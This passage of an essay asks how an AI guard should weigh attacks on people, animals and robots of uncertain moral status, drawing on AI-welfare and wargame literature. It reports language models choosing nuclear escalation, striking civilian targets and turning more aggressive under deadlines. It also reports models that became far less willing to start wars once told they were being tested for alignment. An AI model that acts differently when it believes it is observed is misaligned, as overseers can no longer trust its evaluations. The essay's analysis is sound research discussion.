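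When a game had a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of its eight games. The deadline was a fixed date for victory or defeat, not half a second to react. Still, the change suggests that a company should not assume its AI guard will be as restrained when a victim is about to die as when a vandal is slowly picking a lock.

Payne also added random accidents that made some actions harsher than the model had chosen. The opponent saw only the action and could not tell it was an accident. A guard that throws a mechanic by mistake creates the same problem, because the mechanic's colleagues see an attack and may respond as if it were one.

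The case for uniform defence assumes that the protector will behave consistently, but it may not. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When a model was asked the same question five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. A company that wants a predictable guard would do better to set the limit on force in separate software that the model cannot override.

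Instructions can also make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small model from Mistral. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random reduced it by up to 48 per cent. They tested only one model, but a designer could easily try both measures in a guard.

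No published study appears to have run Lin-Greenberg's test on language models, varying only whether the aircraft shot down has a crew. Jensen and colleagues varied which country made the decision and how the question described the danger. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, recorded the targets three models chose in 90 simulations and found that all three sometimes struck civilian targets. This finding is evidence about whom models are willing to harm, but not about how they respond when someone else harms a person or a machine.

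The closest experiment is in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts that included high or low numbers of civilian and military victims. A high forecast of civilian victims reduced their willingness more than twice as much as a high forecast of military victims. The models therefore distinguished between kinds of human victim, but none of the forecasts concerned machines.

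Telling the models, in one added sentence, that they were being tested for alignment with human values reduced their average willingness from about 21 to 7. Researchers who test whether a guard shows restraint when defending machines should therefore not tell it that it is being tested. In a simple experiment, they could show the guard the same attack on a child, a dog, a humanoid robot and a car, let the attacker's friends join in, and record how much force the guard uses at each stage.

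## What is owed to animals and machines whose status is uncertain?

A guard could identify every victim correctly and still not know whether a humanoid robot can suffer. A better camera might stop the guard from mistaking a child for a heap of rubbish, but it would not resolve this uncertainty, because the people who built the robot don't know either.

One response is to defend everything. If nobody knows which animals and machines matter, a guard that protects all of them will never abandon one that matters because somebody misjudged its status. This is probably the most attractive moral argument for status-blind design. It extends the familiar idea in animal and AI ethics that we should err on the side of caution.

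### Which way caution points

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) describe the mistakes of treating a thing as a moral patient and treating a moral patient as a thing. They think the second mistake is often far worse with animals. Farming, research and similar industries kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates a year, and humans have been slow to accept the evidence that these animals matter morally. They think either mistake could do grave harm with AI, so people can't simply err on the side of caution.

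"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be moral patients by about 2035, either because they are conscious or because they can plan and reason robustly enough. It asks AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. It takes no position on how much such systems would matter or what people would owe them.

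Kyle Fish, one of the co-authors, had joined Anthropic as its first AI welfare researcher in autumn 2024, shortly before the report came out. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) calls it premature to devote important resources to the subject while AI is doing other harm, such as spreading bias and disinformation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that giving AI systems rights they don't need could take resources from humans and animals and make the systems harder to monitor and test.

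Caution has already changed the law on animals. A review by Jonathan Birch and colleagues found evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and it informed Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid proper regard to animals' welfare. It does not authorise anyone to injure a man for boiling a lobster. A guard that took the argument for defending everything literally, and had only one level of force, might injure him, or a man swatting a wasp.

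### A certain injury for an uncertain victim

The argument considers what the victim might lose but not what the attacker will lose. Suppose the man in the car park is about to destroy the humanoid robot, and the guard can stop him only by breaking his arm. The guard's designers think there is a 1 per cent chance that this model of robot has as much to lose as a person. They also judge a death to be 50 times as bad as a broken arm. Leaving aside the cost of the robot, the expected harms, measured in broken arms, are:

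- 1 if the guard breaks the man's arm
- 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 if the guard lets him destroy the robot

The guard should therefore let him continue. Breaking his arm would certainly injure a person, with only a small chance of saving anyone.

However, the answer depends on invented numbers. If the chance were above 2 per cent, the same calculation would favour breaking his arm. The harm of destruction is also uncertain. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (2021), Mamak asks whether a robot is "dead" if its body is gone but its data are stored online. If its owner could load the data into a new body, the robot might lose much less than a person who dies.

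Even a modest chance that an entity has moral status should be taken seriously. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines someone who wants $10 a month for a Disney subscription and saves it by deleting an AI system that has a 15 per cent chance of being a person. He compares this to rolling a die to get the subscription when a person nearby will be killed if it lands on 1. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that even a 1 per cent chance that Emma, a hypothetical emulation of a human brain, has moral interests means that people must justify how they treat her.

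Both arguments are about people who would themselves harm the AI system. A guard would harm a third person to protect the system, so the guard also needs to know how much harm that person is liable to. If the robot feels nothing, the man attacking it is a vandal, and a broken arm is more than he is liable to. If the robot can suffer as a person does, he is more like a murderer and is liable to greater harm.

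Suppose instead that the man were pointing a gun at a child, and there was a 15 per cent chance that it was loaded. Most people would probably let the guard break the man's arm. But the gunman would know that he was threatening someone, whereas a man who smashes a robot may have no reason to think he is endangering anyone. That excuse would weaken if good evidence of machine suffering became widely known. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) holds that lowering an AI's wellbeing without producing an offsetting benefit would be wrong, and a vandal produces none. So the guard may have more reason to restrain the vandal than if he were attacking a car, though not necessarily to injure him.

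Uncertainty about moral status also differs from ordinary classification errors because it does not average out over many cases. If a camera mistakes things for people 1 per cent of the time, a company can expect about ten such mistakes in 1,000 attacks on things. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular model of robot can suffer, and all 1,000 attacks are on that model, either every victim can suffer or none can. A company that let its guards break attackers' arms to defend that model would run a 99 per cent risk of breaking 1,000 arms to protect machines that feel nothing.

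*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues for precaution because failing to recognise a being that matters can cause serious and irreversible harm. An attacker's fractured skull can also be irreversible, so the same reasoning protects the attacker. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) holds that the precautionary principle requires only measures that involve relatively small sacrifices. Shouting, standing in the way and taking a blow on the casing meet that condition, but breaking a man's arm does not. Moral uncertainty is therefore a much better reason to ignore the defended entity's moral status when deciding whether to intervene than when deciding how much force to allow.

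### Possible persons and lesser patients

A designer might try giving beings of uncertain status a fraction of a person's protection. In the later essay *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel imagines an AI system called Billy that has a 15 per cent chance of deserving a person's full rights. If each such system counts for 15 per cent of a human, a rescuer should save seven of them before one human (7 × 0.15 = 1.05), but the human before six of them (6 × 0.15 = 0.9).

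Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory. If the systems are persons, they would get far less than they deserve. If they are no more conscious than toasters, a human would die to save seven of them. He thinks a patchwork of rights might work better, such as full protection against assault but no right to rescue. That would be hard to apply to a guard, because its job is to rescue victims from assault. His preferred solution is to avoid building AI systems whose status is this uncertain. McClelland replies that people also disagree about which systems are uncertain. The solution also doesn't help with crabs and wasps, which already exist.

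Having a 15 per cent chance of being a person differs from having 15 per cent of a person's moral status. On a graded view, a being can definitely matter, but less than a person does. Its protections might differ from a person's in weight or in kind, and the difference matters when there are many victims. Suppose the man is about to kill a hundred dogs. If a dog's protection against death differs from a person's only in weight, a hundred dogs might together justify breaking his arm. If the protection of dogs never includes injuring an attacker, no number of dogs would justify it.

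Graded views of moral status have trouble explaining human equality. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that the properties philosophers usually cite, such as sentience or sophisticated thought, come in degrees. If a child outranks a dog because she can think in more complex ways, a clever adult should outrank the child. The paper concludes that there is no principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are superior to animals.

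Wendler (2023), in *Life Without Degrees of Moral Status*, argues that moral status does not come in degrees because no property gives one being a higher status than another. Belief in degrees would also mean, uncomfortably, that robots or genetically enhanced people could come to outrank the rest of us. An AI guard that accepted such a ranking might injure a man more readily to defend an enhanced person than to defend an ordinary child.

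Wendler's view would not require the guard to treat every victim alike, since the child would still lose more by dying than the dog would. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* distinguishes how good or bad an animal's life can be from how much its welfare matters morally. A guard that also gave the child's welfare extra weight because of her richer mental life might count the same difference twice.

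Wendler's view also doesn't remove the worry about superior robots. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI system that could feel a trillion times more pleasure than any human. Even if it had the same status as everyone else, it might have far more to lose. A designer who wanted to stop the guard from sacrificing people for that system would need a separate limit on force, perhaps based on people's rights.

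### Duties that grow with the evidence

The framework in Mikeda's 2026 paper ties duties to the strength of the evidence about an AI system. It covers five features, with three thresholds for each. The table gives examples of the duties each threshold triggers.

| Feature | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Document design decisions | Hold an ethical review | Presume that the system is conscious |
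| Feelings, good or bad | Avoid causing bad states gratuitously | Monitor welfare and reduce bad states | Promote welfare |
| Awareness of its own thinking | Be open about its abilities and limits | Tell it about significant changes | Seek something like consent before altering its thinking |
| A sense of its own past and future | Consider continuity when updating it | Preserve its memory where feasible | Protect it strongly against termination |
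| Pursuit of goals | Document its goals | Respect its goals where this is safe | Avoid interfering with it |

The four features other than consciousness matter morally only once the evidence for consciousness reaches its second threshold. Mikeda avoids Wendler's objection by basing the duties on what can harm or benefit a system rather than on the system's rank.

None of the duties in Mikeda's framework involves using force. Protection against termination comes closest, but Mikeda has in mind a company that might delete its own system. A guard that borrowed the framework could take harmless steps to protect any machine, but consider injuring an attacker only to protect a machine above the third threshold for consciousness. Experts could assess each robot model in advance, so the guard would not have to judge in half a second whether the robot in front of it was conscious. They would have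 to reassess the model after each major update.

Mikeda assesses two existing systems and concludes that neither warrants strong protection. Both show only weak evidence of consciousness. Replika, an AI companion, remembers earlier conversations but shows no credible evidence of feelings. OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, monitors its own work, keeps a lasting memory and pursues goals.

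The thresholds are provisional, and OpenClaw's case shows how easily a verdict could change. One of Mikeda's two scoring methods counts features, and an entity needs only three at the first threshold to reach the second of four stages. OpenClaw appears to have three, but Mikeda puts it in the first stage. This discrepancy would matter much more if it decided whether a guard could break somebody's arm.

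Mikeda gives less weight to evidence from systems that developers designed to seem conscious. This matters for a protective agent because a manufacturer can easily make a robot scream. Schwitzgebel describes a robot guard in a shopping mall that falls to its knees and begs a shopper to protect it from someone with a crowbar. He assumes that experts would know the robot was no more conscious than a desktop computer. A protective agent that trusted the robot's pleas would injure people to save it.

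McClelland doubts that anybody can estimate the chance of consciousness well enough to apply such thresholds. He suggests asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which researchers have a better chance of answering. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. We can say they don't without deciding whether they are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart.

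If researchers could show that a humanoid robot had no such states, its guard could not cite the robot's suffering as a reason to injure anyone in its defense. If the robot did have them, it would still be uncertain whether it was conscious. McClelland's proposal is therefore better at ruling machines out than at showing which ones deserve forceful protection. It also assumes that only beings with good or bad experiences matter, which some philosophers deny.

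### A robot or a human

Mamak asks whom people should save if they can save only a robot or a human, and compares four approaches to moral status:

- If status depends on properties such as sentience, the answer depends on the robot. A robot with an insect's abilities should come after the human, but one with human abilities might have an equal claim, and one with greater abilities might even come first.
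- On a view derived from Kant, people should treat robots well only because cruelty to them would damage our humanity. The human comes first.
- If status depends on relationships between humans and robots, the human probably comes first, but Mamak finds this approach the least clear.
- In environmental ethics, the human comes first on human-centred views but not necessarily on views that value whole ecosystems.

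The last approach had a real test in 2016, when a worker at Cincinnati Zoo killed a gorilla to protect a three-year-old who had fallen into its enclosure. Some environmental ethicists were not certain that this was right.

The law is much clearer. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows killing when it is absolutely necessary to defend "any person from unlawful violence", but not to defend a robot or an animal. In Poland, someone who fails to help a person in immediate danger of death or grievous injury can go to prison for up to three years, unless helping would put the rescuer or another person in similar danger. Danger to a robot does not excuse a failure to help, and Mamak compares the robot to an expensive coat that a witness must use to smother the flames on a burning person, even if this ruins the coat.

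Mamak concludes that anyone who knowingly lets a human die to save a robot could be committing a crime. This depends on local law, since England and most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. A witness who saved the robot because they mistook it for a human would lack the necessary intent, but the human would still die. Mamak therefore recommends that humanoid robots carry a mark visible from a distance, such as a light on the head.

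If separate attackers threatened a child and a humanoid robot, a guard following current law should go to the child first. This priority doesn't settle how much force to use. If the robot were the only victim, the guard would be choosing between the robot and its attacker, and the law would generally treat the robot as property.

### What people expect of a protector

People may not rank victims as the law does. Mamak cites experiments by Nijssen and colleagues (2019), in which participants could save a group of people by sacrificing a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot. Those who thought a robot had feelings were less willing to sacrifice it. Mamak finds this alarming, because people could die if rescuers hesitated in the same way. The result also suggests that a manufacturer could get its robots more protection by making them look sad.

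*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident and collected about 40 million decisions. Participants chose between two outcomes that differed in up to nine ways, including whether the car spared humans or pets. According to MIT News, the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old.

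The forced-choice format may have produced some of these preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, concluded from several studies with a different design that the format explained people's apparent wish to treat human lives unequally. Their criticism concerns differences among humans, such as age and wealth, so it does not show that the format also produced the preference for humans over pets. Even so, choosing to save a human over a pet when one must die does not show how much more the human matters.

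*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on what people expect of a robot rescuer. In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two who caused the accident.

In the first experiment, participants rated the robot's decision about one point higher on a seven-point scale when it saved the fisherman. For the human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. When both sides were equally to blame or equally innocent, participants preferred the lifeguard to save two people instead of one. They judged a robot more harshly than a human for saving only one. Across the experiments, innocence affected their judgements more than the number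 of people saved did.

All the victims in the experiments were human, so the results do not show whether people want a robot to save a child before a dog. The results show that people want a rescuer to consider who is at fault, which a status-blind guard could do. They also suggest that the public would be slow to forgive a company whose guard saved the wrong victim.

Surveys like these can help a company predict which decisions people will accept and where human rescuers might hesitate. They cannot show whether a robot feels pain, and none of these studies covered how badly a protector may hurt an attacker. Popular opinion about who matters can also be terribly wrong. A survey of white Kentuckians in 1832 might well have ranked an enslaved person's life below a white person's, and a guard should not have acted on that ranking.
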